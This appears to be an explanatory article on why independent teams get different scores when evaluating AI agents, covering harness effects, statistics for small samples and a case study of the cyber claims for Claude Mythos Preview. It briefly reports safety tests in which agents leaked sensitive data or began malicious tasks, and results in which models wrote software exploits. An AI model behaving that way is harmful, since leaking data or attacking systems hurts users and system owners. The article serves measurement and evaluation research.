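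If one team's harness lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking of the models stays the same. The ranking changes only when a harness helps some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and calculated the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of the variation that reflects differences that would persist under new conditions.

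Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular harness, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Because the data covered so few harnesses, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. For example, if the interaction between models and harnesses varies as much as the models' true abilities do, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.80 with four, however many tasks there are. An organiser who wants to rank models should therefore usually recruit a team with a different harness before writing more tasks.

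### How the pilot teams closed a gap

The 2024 pilot also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five points.

The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

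A team should correct a program that can't read a correct answer, but the SQuAD2.0 gap arose because one prompt had four examples and the other had none. Both kinds of prompt are equally legitimate, so changing one to match the other would only hide how much the score depends on the prompt. Singapore AISI reports that the institutes instead considered the whole range of scores that different prompts produced.

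The institutes looked for faults in GSM8K because their scores differed. If all three had cut off the model's reasoning at the same point, their scores would have matched and they might never have checked. Teams should therefore review a sample of one another's transcripts even when their scores match. They should also look as hard for faults that raised a score as for faults that lowered one. Otherwise, the team with the unusual result will do all the correcting.

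### An order for reconciliation

Teams first need a rule for when to investigate a gap between their scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, flags gaps of more than 5% of the scale. This works for large benchmarks, but with 40 tasks and scores near 50%, chance alone often produces gaps of 10 points. For small tests, a better rule is to investigate gaps larger than about twice their standard error.

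The teams then exchange transcripts and the settings needed to interpret them. The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends keeping logs of both the tested model and any AI judge, the exact version of the evaluation code, and labels that separate trial runs from final ones. Without those labels, a team could mistake another team's debugging runs for results.

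Next, each team scores the other's runs with its own rule. Since the model's outputs stay fixed, any change in the score must come from the rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for eight coding systems that appear on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two official rankings disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs of systems. Applying a GSO-style rule to the SWE-fficiency outputs cut this to 6 and raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.45 to 0.76, so the scoring rule explained part of the mismatch. The reverse swap, which applied a SWE-fficiency-style rule to the GSO outputs, made agreement worse, so teams should test the swap in both directions.

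Rescoring is especially important when AI models do the grading. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that some judges consistently gave higher scores than others on two tests of conversation. On one test, these differences accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score under the default settings.

If a gap remains after rescoring, the teams swap setups, each running the other's harness with the other's budget. Suppose team A reports 20% and team B reports 60% on the same tasks. If A gets about 60% with B's setup, the setup caused the gap. If A still gets 20%, the teams should look for another cause, such as a different checkpoint or a fault in A's connection to the model.

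The teams change one factor at a time. For example, if two setups differ in harness and token budget, the teams test all four combinations.

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's harness | 20% | 25% |
| Team B's harness | 30% | 60% |

Starting from team A's setup, the larger token budget alone adds 5 points and team B's better harness alone adds 10. Together they add 40, because B's harness makes much better use of the extra tokens. A team that only changed one factor at a time from A's setup would have explained 15 of the 40 points. With more than two or three factors, testing every combination takes too many runs, but teams can at least change each factor separately from both A's setup and B's.

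Finally, the teams report what they could not explain. Some unexplained differences are normal. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) divided the variation in reasoning scores among tasks, systems, reruns and token use. Reruns alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation, but nothing the researchers had recorded explained about a quarter of it. The final report should give each team's first score, every correction with its reason, and the remaining gap. Readers can then see whether the teams came to agree by finding faults or by one team adopting another's method.

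### The third joint exercise

After a second exercise on languages, the institutes moved on to testing agents in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of this work. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattacks. Participants came from nine institutes and government offices. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the institutes did not name the models.

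In the cyber part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier tasks). They began from a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then changed some settings and kept the rest fixed. This design measures the effect of each setting well, but it provides little evidence of how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had built its own test.

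| Setting | What the teams tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E got worse at high values; F barely changed |
| Attempts | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell for the first five, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 5 million; smaller limits simulated from transcripts | Almost no gain beyond 1 million |
| Prompts | Extra reasoning instructions; a worked example | No significant effect |
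| Tools | Removing direct access to Python or the command line | A slight drop; the models found workarounds |

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Model F may have avoided this drop because its other sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, which limits the effect of temperature. Two teams may therefore report the same temperature but sample differently. The summary of this result in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* swaps the two models, but the detailed data support the full report.

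Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model had been repeating itself. Newer models make much better use of large budgets, so these limits would be a poor guide for testing them.

Faults in the test environment could have changed the ranking. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the test machine could not download a file that was available to anyone with a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

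In baseline runs at a slightly higher temperature, E solved about 68% of Intercode attempts and F about 57%. If those rates and the fault rates apply to the same runs, and if every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, E would have scored about 72% and F about 74%. The second assumption is extreme, since Seah and colleagues note that most of the affected tasks were still solvable another way, but the calculation shows that E's 11-point lead is less certain than it appears.

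In the other part of the exercise, two AI judges and human annotators assessed whether agents had behaved safely, in nine languages. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators marked it as a failure, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

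Some of the disagreement between AI judges and human annotators comes from unclear rules, because the annotators also differed with each other over borderline cases. But if one AI judge's disagreements all went in the same direction, using it in place of people would change the pass rate by more than 20 percentage points. Teams that use AI judges should first have people mark a shared sample, and should agree on what counts as a failure before they look at the results.

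### The Korean and Singaporean test of 2026

A later exercise comes closer to a true replication. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the Korean and Singaporean institutes each ran the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios ten times on three models, in their own environments. Both institutes checked whether the agents did the work correctly and whether they kept sensitive data safe.

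| Model | Fully safe: Singapore | Fully safe: Korea | Safe and correct: Singapore | Safe and correct: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them different scores. If a company had promised to release only models that were fully safe in at least half of their runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore's tests and failed in Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in setup and harness, some of which they had accepted in order to see how such choices affect the results.

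Exclusions also complicate the comparison. The institutes left out runs that hit a step limit, which for Model C removed 41 of Korea's 110 runs but only 13 of Singapore's. A model can also look safe because it is not competent enough to reach the step at which it could leak anything, and Korea marked 82% of Model C's safety checks as not applicable because the agent never got that far.

The judging was more consistent than in the third exercise, at least on correctness. The institutes had broken each scenario into specific yes-or-no conditions, such as whether any email disclosed a password. In a sample of 10% of the runs, people and the AI judge disagreed on 6% to 7% of the correctness results and 18% of the safety results.

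In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the focus of its next work. The exercise by Korea and Singapore is still the institutes' most informative published test of whether two of them get the same result.

### HiBayES: estimating the effects together

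The institutes analysed the cyber results with HiBayES, a statistical package from the UK institute. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it for nested data, in which runs belong to tasks, tasks belong to benchmarks, and several models attempt them all. A plain average discards this structure. For several teams, a basic version of such a model would be

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + model + team + task

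where *p* is the chance of success on one run. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits success rates because a rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The Korean and Singaporean results show why this scale helps. On the combined measure, Model A led Model B by 26 points in Singapore and only 5 in Korea, so the institutes seem to disagree about the size of the gap. But A's odds of success were about four times B's in Singapore and three times B's in Korea, which is much closer agreement.

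The package estimates all the effects at once and uses partial pooling, which moves estimates that are based on little data towards the group average. If an AI model succeeds in its only two runs on a task, a plain average gives a success rate of 100%. A hierarchical model gives a lower estimate if the AI model usually fails on similar tasks, and the adjustment shrinks as more runs are added. Luettgau and colleagues intend the method to work even with 20 data points or fewer.

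*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also supports this approach. It compared four methods and found that the ones ignoring nesting could produce false differences between models. On an agentic test, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the best simple alternative, which resamples whole groups of results.

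In the third exercise, the best-fitting version grouped tasks by benchmark and let temperature affect each model differently. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. The only other clear effect of a setting was that Model E did worse at high temperatures.

If team A used only harness A and team B used only harness B, neither HiBayES nor any other statistical method can separate the effect of the team from the effect of the harness. HiBayES will still produce an estimate, but it will depend on the analyst's starting assumptions. With only three teams, the estimated spread between teams will also depend on such assumptions. Organisers should therefore plan some overlap, such as having every team run five tasks with a common harness.

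### Transect: comparing what happened in long runs

Statistics can show that two teams' runs differ, but not what the agent did differently. The log of a single long run can fill hundreds of pages. In October 2026, researchers at the UK institute and Meridian Labs published *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool for this problem. The user first writes a specification that defines the activities to look for. The tool then puts the run on a timeline with one step for each output. It extracts recorded events, such as token use and compactions, directly from the log, and AI judges label the agent's activities.

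Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check the label. One judge can label a run once or several times, or several judges can label it independently. The tool records which judges took part and how much they agreed.

Pilditch and colleagues used a timeline to analyse one AI research project carried out by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. The run used almost 13 million tokens and 79 sub-agents, which did 89% of the writing by token count. The timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on practical operations and on producing the paper, with little sign of a sustained hypothesis-forming stage. A score for the finished paper would not have revealed this.

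Two teams with conflicting results could apply the same specification to both sets of runs and look for where the runs diverge. They might find that the agent explored the network equally well in both setups but forgot a password after compaction in only one. To confirm the cause, they would still need to rerun the test and change only the compaction. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that judges can agree with one another and be wrong, and that describing a few runs in detail does not make up for having too few.

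### When a failure to replicate is only bad luck

If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A second team could therefore do everything correctly, see no successes, and report that it had failed to replicate a true claim.

If a team sees no successes in *n* attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level.

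| Runs, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 10% | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Two teams' results can also look contradictory when they aren't. If one team reports three successes in ten runs and another reports none in ten, a standard exact test finds no significant difference. The first team would need at least five successes for the difference to be significant. The accurate description of such a result is "too few runs to tell", not "failed to replicate".

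These calculations assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of success, but Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find that repeated evaluations, especially of agents, often vary more than the standard formula allows. For example, if a server fault spoiled all ten runs on one afternoon, the team has in effect one failure, and the true success rate could be far above 26%.

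An average success rate of 10% could mean that a model solves every task one time in ten, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. In the third joint exercise, Model E had both successes and failures on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F on 57%. If a model solves a task half the time and two teams each try it once, they will disagree half the time. Teams should therefore compare success rates on each task before they argue about which tasks the model "can" do.

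### Combining the teams' results

An average is the right summary for comparing two models. Each team should first calculate the difference between the models in its own setup, and the organiser should then average those differences. This removes any shift that affects both models equally. In the Korean and Singaporean test, the institutes' scores for full safety differed by 22 points, but Model A led Model B by 21 points at both. The method works less well when a setup favours one model, as the results for safety and correctness combined show.

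The organiser should not weight teams only by their reported margins of error. Combining the UK and US results on SQuAD2.0 that way would give an average of 79.3 with a standard error of 0.2, although neither team's score was within three points of that average. If the calculation also includes the spread between teams, all three institutes count almost equally. Their average is 77.8 with a standard error of 2.7, and with only three teams the 95% interval runs from about 66 to 90.

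For a claim about what a model can do, the relevant figure is the best credible result, since an attacker would use the best method available. A result is credible if it stays within the agreed limits on budget and help, and reviewers have confirmed its successes from the transcripts. NAAIMES similarly recommends the mean for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk.

The highest of several teams' scores is usually too high, as is the highest score when one team tries many harnesses. Suppose four teams have equally good setups with a true success rate of 30%, and each does 40 runs. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, and the highest of the four will average about 37%. With ten such teams, it will average about 41%.

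The remedy is also the same. The organiser freezes the best setup and reports only its score from fresh runs on unused tasks. NAAIMES describes tuning and testing on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rough guide, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and saving the rest for the final test. With a set of 40 networks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, so teams testing a dangerous capability may need to write more tasks.

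The organiser should also compare which tasks each team's setup solved. Hardy and colleagues found that a different harness can change the set of solved tasks without improving the overall score. If two teams each break into 10 of 40 networks but have only five in common, someone with both harnesses could break into 15. Luck also inflates that total, so it too needs to be checked with fresh runs.

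### Deciding when teams still disagree

A decision-maker should first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If three teams report 5%, 12% and 20% and the danger threshold is 50%, the release can go ahead on the agreed terms while the teams continue to debate the cause. The decision is harder when credible results fall on both sides of the threshold or close to it.

For such cases, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a decision rule based on probability instead of a single score. Suppose the threshold is a 25% success rate and a model succeeds in 8 of 40 independent runs. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about a 27% chance that the model's true rate is above the threshold. A full calculation would also include the variation between teams, which would make the answer less certain.

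The probability of danger that justifies restricting a model depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards and *C* is the harm from restricting a harmless one, it is better to restrict when the probability of danger exceeds *C*/(*H* + *C*). If the first mistake would be ten times as bad as the second, this is about 9%, so a 27% chance justifies restrictions even though the model is probably below the threshold. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but writing down estimates shows whether people disagree about the model or about how much risk to accept.

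A majority vote would be a poor way to settle a claim that a model lacks a capability. If one team crosses the threshold with a confirmed method and fresh runs, the decision-maker should act on that result even if the other teams' scores are low, unless that team's setup needs resources that no plausible attacker has.

This gives every team a veto, so adding teams makes a false alarm more likely. If each of eight teams has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. Requiring the same setup to cross it again on fresh runs cuts that chance to about 2%. Having a different team do those runs also guards against errors in the first team's scoring or environment.

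A lab may reach a release date before fresh runs finish, so it is safest to decide in advance what happens in that case. For a severe risk, the default should be a limited release, with the disputed capability blocked for most users and a fixed date for the deciding test. Without that date, a lab could keep a model unrestricted by disputing every unwelcome result, or a cautious regulator could restrict it indefinitely because one team remained unconvinced.

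Sometimes the teams agree on every score but disagree about what the scores mean, for instance because one team thinks the test networks are much easier to attack than real ones. More runs won't resolve that disagreement. The decision-maker needs evidence about real networks, such as results from professional penetration testers on both test and real networks, and should treat the claim as covering only the tested networks until that evidence is available.

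## A worked case: the cyber claims for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their software. Anthropic planned to withhold the model from the public because it was unusually good at finding and attacking weaknesses in code. Within weeks, security companies, a government institute and the maintainer of a widely used program had published results that seemed to confirm or refute this, but three of the most cited tests did not use Mythos.

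### What Anthropic claimed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made two claims that later coverage often merged. The discovery claim was that Mythos could find previously unknown software flaws. The exploitation claim was that it could turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has forbidden, such as taking control of a computer. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

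Anthropic reported that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and said that thousands of its findings were of high or critical severity. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Software makers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic described only a few and published hashes of some other reports and exploits. It acknowledged that the hashes do not prove anything about what the files contain. Expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

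The harness was simple. Each copy of the model worked in an isolated environment with the program and its source code, and received a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model had already ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and different copies started from different files. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. For OpenBSD, Anthropic did about 1,000 runs for less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The runs also found several dozen other problems. Anthropic did not report how many runs had examined the file with the 27-year-old flaw, which made later tests hard to interpret.

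One of Anthropic's experiments compared how well models discover flaws by giving each model one run at each of about 7,000 points where outside data enters open-source programs. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275. A crash reveals a flaw, but often not a serious one. At the highest level, full control of the program, Mythos succeeded on ten targets and the older models on none.

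The evidence on exploitation was stronger. When Anthropic gave both models flaws from Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. The test version lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, with no human help after the first request. In Linux, Anthropic reported, Mythos found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network but failed to turn them into working remote attacks.

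### Tests with public models

Three security companies tested whether publicly available models could match these results. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that the advantage in this field lies in the system around a model rather than the model itself. Fort founded AISLE, which runs an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reached a similar conclusion and ended with an advertisement for the company's product. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) disagreed with AISLE, but it recommended having conventional software pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, advice that also suits Semgrep because it sells code scanners.

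| | Fort, AISLE | Vidoc Security | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can small, cheap models recognise the published flaws? | Can public models reproduce the published cases? | Can public models find two of the flaws without hints? |
| Model version | Eight small or open models | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| Information given | The flawed function, its context and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the type of error | The file with the flaw, and access to the rest of the code | The file with the flaw; in a second test, only the flawed function |
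| Harness | None | opencode, an open-source coding agent, working through the file in chunks | One plain request to find the vulnerability |
| Budget | One call per flaw | Three runs per case, under $30 per file | Eight runs per model in each test |
| Result: FreeBSD | 8 of 8 models found it | Both models found it in 3 of 3 runs | Whole file: GPT-5.4 partly correct in 2 of 8 runs, no complete answers |
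| Result: OpenBSD | 1 of 8 models explained it fully | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none | Whole file: Qwen partly correct in 1 of 8 runs, no complete answers |

AISLE's test shows that small models can recognise a flaw once someone has found the right few dozen lines. Anthropic's model had to search a whole operating system, where nearly all the code is sound. Fort acknowledged this difference and wrote that his results were an upper bound on what the same models would do in an unaided search. He replied that a good harness narrows the search before the model looks closely, so it is fair to test the last step.

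That reply works only if the model can also recognise sound code. After a reader raised this point, AISLE gave its models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, and only one was right every time on both versions. False alarms at this rate would make a search useless. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that found all ten but raised a false alarm on even 5% of the sound functions would report about 500 false flaws along with the ten real ones.

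Vidoc's and Semgrep's results are harder to reconcile, because both tested two of the same models on the same flaws. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If its success rate had been the same in both tests, the chance that all three successes in the eleven runs would be Vidoc's is 1 in 165, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

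The two companies meant different things by a run. Vidoc first asked the model to divide the file into chunks, then sent a separate agent to examine each chunk. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, so one Vidoc run could involve 42 close readings, while a run in Semgrep's test involved one reading of the whole file. Semgrep's second experiment supports this explanation. When Opus 4.6 was given only the flawed OpenBSD function, it explained the flaw fully in one of eight runs and identified two of its three elements in the other seven.

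Vidoc and Semgrep also scored answers differently. Vidoc counted a run as exact if the model reached the same underlying cause. Semgrep gave full marks only to answers that included particular details, and no model earned full marks for the FreeBSD flaw, even when given only the flawed function. Yet Semgrep wrote that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini all identified the nature of that flaw. Keyword scoring could also be too generous. One DeepSeek answer earned full marks for mentioning every element of the OpenBSD flaw, although it concluded that the code was safe.

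Semgrep's eight failures are also weak evidence that a model could not find the flaw in a larger search. A model that finds the flaw in 5% of runs would fail all eight about 66% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 runs. Anthropic had done 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files. Without Mythos's success rate on the relevant file, nobody could tell whether it was better than Opus 4.6 at spotting the flaw or just had more chances.

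Vidoc did not publish a count of false alarms from the other chunks, so readers cannot tell how much checking a user would have had to do. Vidoc also did not try to build an exploit, and AISLE only asked its models to describe how one might work. All three companies therefore tested discovery, or part of it, but did not test Anthropic's better-supported claim about exploitation.

Commentators often cited AISLE's test as showing more than it did. The security writer Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester, reports that Schneier advises AISLE. But the review understates the models' performance when it describes them as mostly failing even after Semgrep had pointed them to the right function.

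### Tests of Mythos itself

AISI had access to Mythos and published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, after receiving a newer checkpoint, it repeated part of the work for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Neither AISI nor the third tester, Daniel Stenberg, sells security products. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened when his project received a report from the model.

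| | AISI, April | AISI, May | Stenberg, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model solve expert hacking tasks and take over a simulated company network? | Does a newer checkpoint do better? | Can the model find flaws in heavily audited code? |
| Model version | Early checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Mythos, checkpoint not named |
| Information given | A goal and access to an undefended network | The same | About 178,000 lines of source code |
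| Harness | AISI's own | AISI's own | Chosen by another person with access, using several copies of the model |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per network attempt, 50 million per expert task | Up to 100 million tokens per network attempt | Not stated |
| Result | 73% on expert tasks; full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts | Full takeover in 6 of 10 attempts; a second network in 3 of 10 | Five reported security flaws, of which one was real |

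AISI's company network requires 32 steps, and in the April test Mythos completed 22 of them on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete the second network, which represents industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against active defenders. These tests cover a wider range of skills than either of Anthropic's main claims, because attacking a network also involves exploring it, stealing passwords and moving between machines.

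Stenberg had expected the curl scan to produce a long list of flaws. It reported five, of which his team judged three to be false alarms, one to be an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and one to be a flaw of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not list as security flaws, and these descriptions had hardly any errors. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

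A short list could mean that the model was weak or that few flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* counts against the second explanation, reporting that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more flaws, four of medium severity and the rest low. The scan had therefore missed real flaws. But many people took part in that effort, while Stenberg describes one initial scan, run by someone he does not name on a budget he does not give. Although the missed flaws are good evidence about that scan, they are weak evidence about the most that Mythos could find.

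### Why the headlines conflicted

The technology site The Decoder published articles on both sides. *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* drew on the AISLE and Vidoc tests, and *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* drew on AISI's May results. The results behind both articles were accurate. Small models had recognised flaws in selected code, and a newer version of Mythos had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks.

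Many comparisons between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the early checkpoint. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) relied on AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had taken over the company network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint, which AISI had not yet tested. Readers could easily assume that results for the early checkpoint applied to the one that companies were using.

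The newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 looked like a doubling, but ten attempts are too few to show one. The two checkpoints had nine successes in twenty attempts between them. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 if the checkpoints were equally good:

2 × (25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

The denominator is the number of ways to choose which nine of the twenty attempts succeeded. The terms in the bracket count the ways the early checkpoint could have had three, two, one or none of those successes, and the factor of two adds the equally uneven splits in which the early checkpoint did better. A gap this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons between equally good checkpoints. Since the early checkpoint succeeded 3 times, the newer one would have needed 9 successes to reach the usual standard of significance. AISI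 would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to reliably tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

The second network adds a little evidence. If the early checkpoint failed all ten attempts there, as Epoch AI's account implies, the same test gives a probability of about 0.21 for the change to 3 in 10. Both results point towards a real improvement, but the counts of full takeovers alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The number of steps completed in each attempt would be more informative. By the May report, AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 was also 3 in 10, so the same calculation applies to the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos.

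Some tests had also become too easy to separate the best models. In the May report, Mythos succeeded in every run on AISI's six longest hacking tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, even with a small token budget. On the expert tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives averages of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. AISI had earlier published 73% for Mythos. AISI's two figures for Mythos differ by 4.4 points, which is more than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead.

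### Harder tests of exploitation

Two academic benchmarks released after the announcement left more room for higher scores. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on both. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, along with its fix. A program then checks how far the model's exploit gets. The benchmark has 41 flaws and allows 300 turns per attempt.

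Mythos reached the top level, running any code it chose, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that level with the same harness, but one did on two flaws with its developer's own harness. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* identifies that model as GPT-5.5, and gives average scores of 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos and 5.51 for GPT-5.5 when the harness sent occasional prompts to keep them working. Without those prompts, Mythos scored 9.55 and GPT-5.5 4.30. Mythos cost far more to run.

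ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit and most of the usual defences switched off. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. If attacks through other flaws also count, the figures are 226 and 36. Mythos leads under either rule, but the ratio of its successes to Opus 4.6's falls from about ten to about six.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, so neither result is a fully independent replication. But academic researchers designed the tasks, and ExploitBench's creators checked all of Anthropic's results and transcripts. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than the original post. Both benchmarks give the model the flaw, so they don't test whether it can find one.

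### Epoch AI's synthesis

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Epoch AI's indexing method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

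The early checkpoint had scored close to GPT-5.5, which is why careful people had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that no model could solve. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI calls the jump in exploitation unambiguous. The interval excludes zero, but it is wide and overlaps with GPT-5.5's. Much of the lead came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on financial contracts that Anthropic helped to develop. Anthropic ran Mythos on all of these except AISI's networks. The estimate would have been considerably more reliable if a second team had rerun a sample of the ExploitBench tasks.

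The evidence on discovery was less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repaired in April. However, Anthropic had promised partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Searching much more would have uncovered more flaws even if Mythos had been no better than its predecessor, and nobody had given an older model the same budget on the same code.

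Users described a more modest advantage. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one user who found that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, and a Cisco executive who said it helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI also concluded that the advance in discovery was probably in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Epoch AI did not treat these users as neutral because they had received free access.

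The closest thing to a fixed test of discovery is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models must find flaws in open-source programs and at least crash the programs. Epoch AI quotes success rates of 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for the later Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that Mythos Preview has a real advantage in discovery, but a much smaller one than in exploitation.

### AISLE's reply and later evidence

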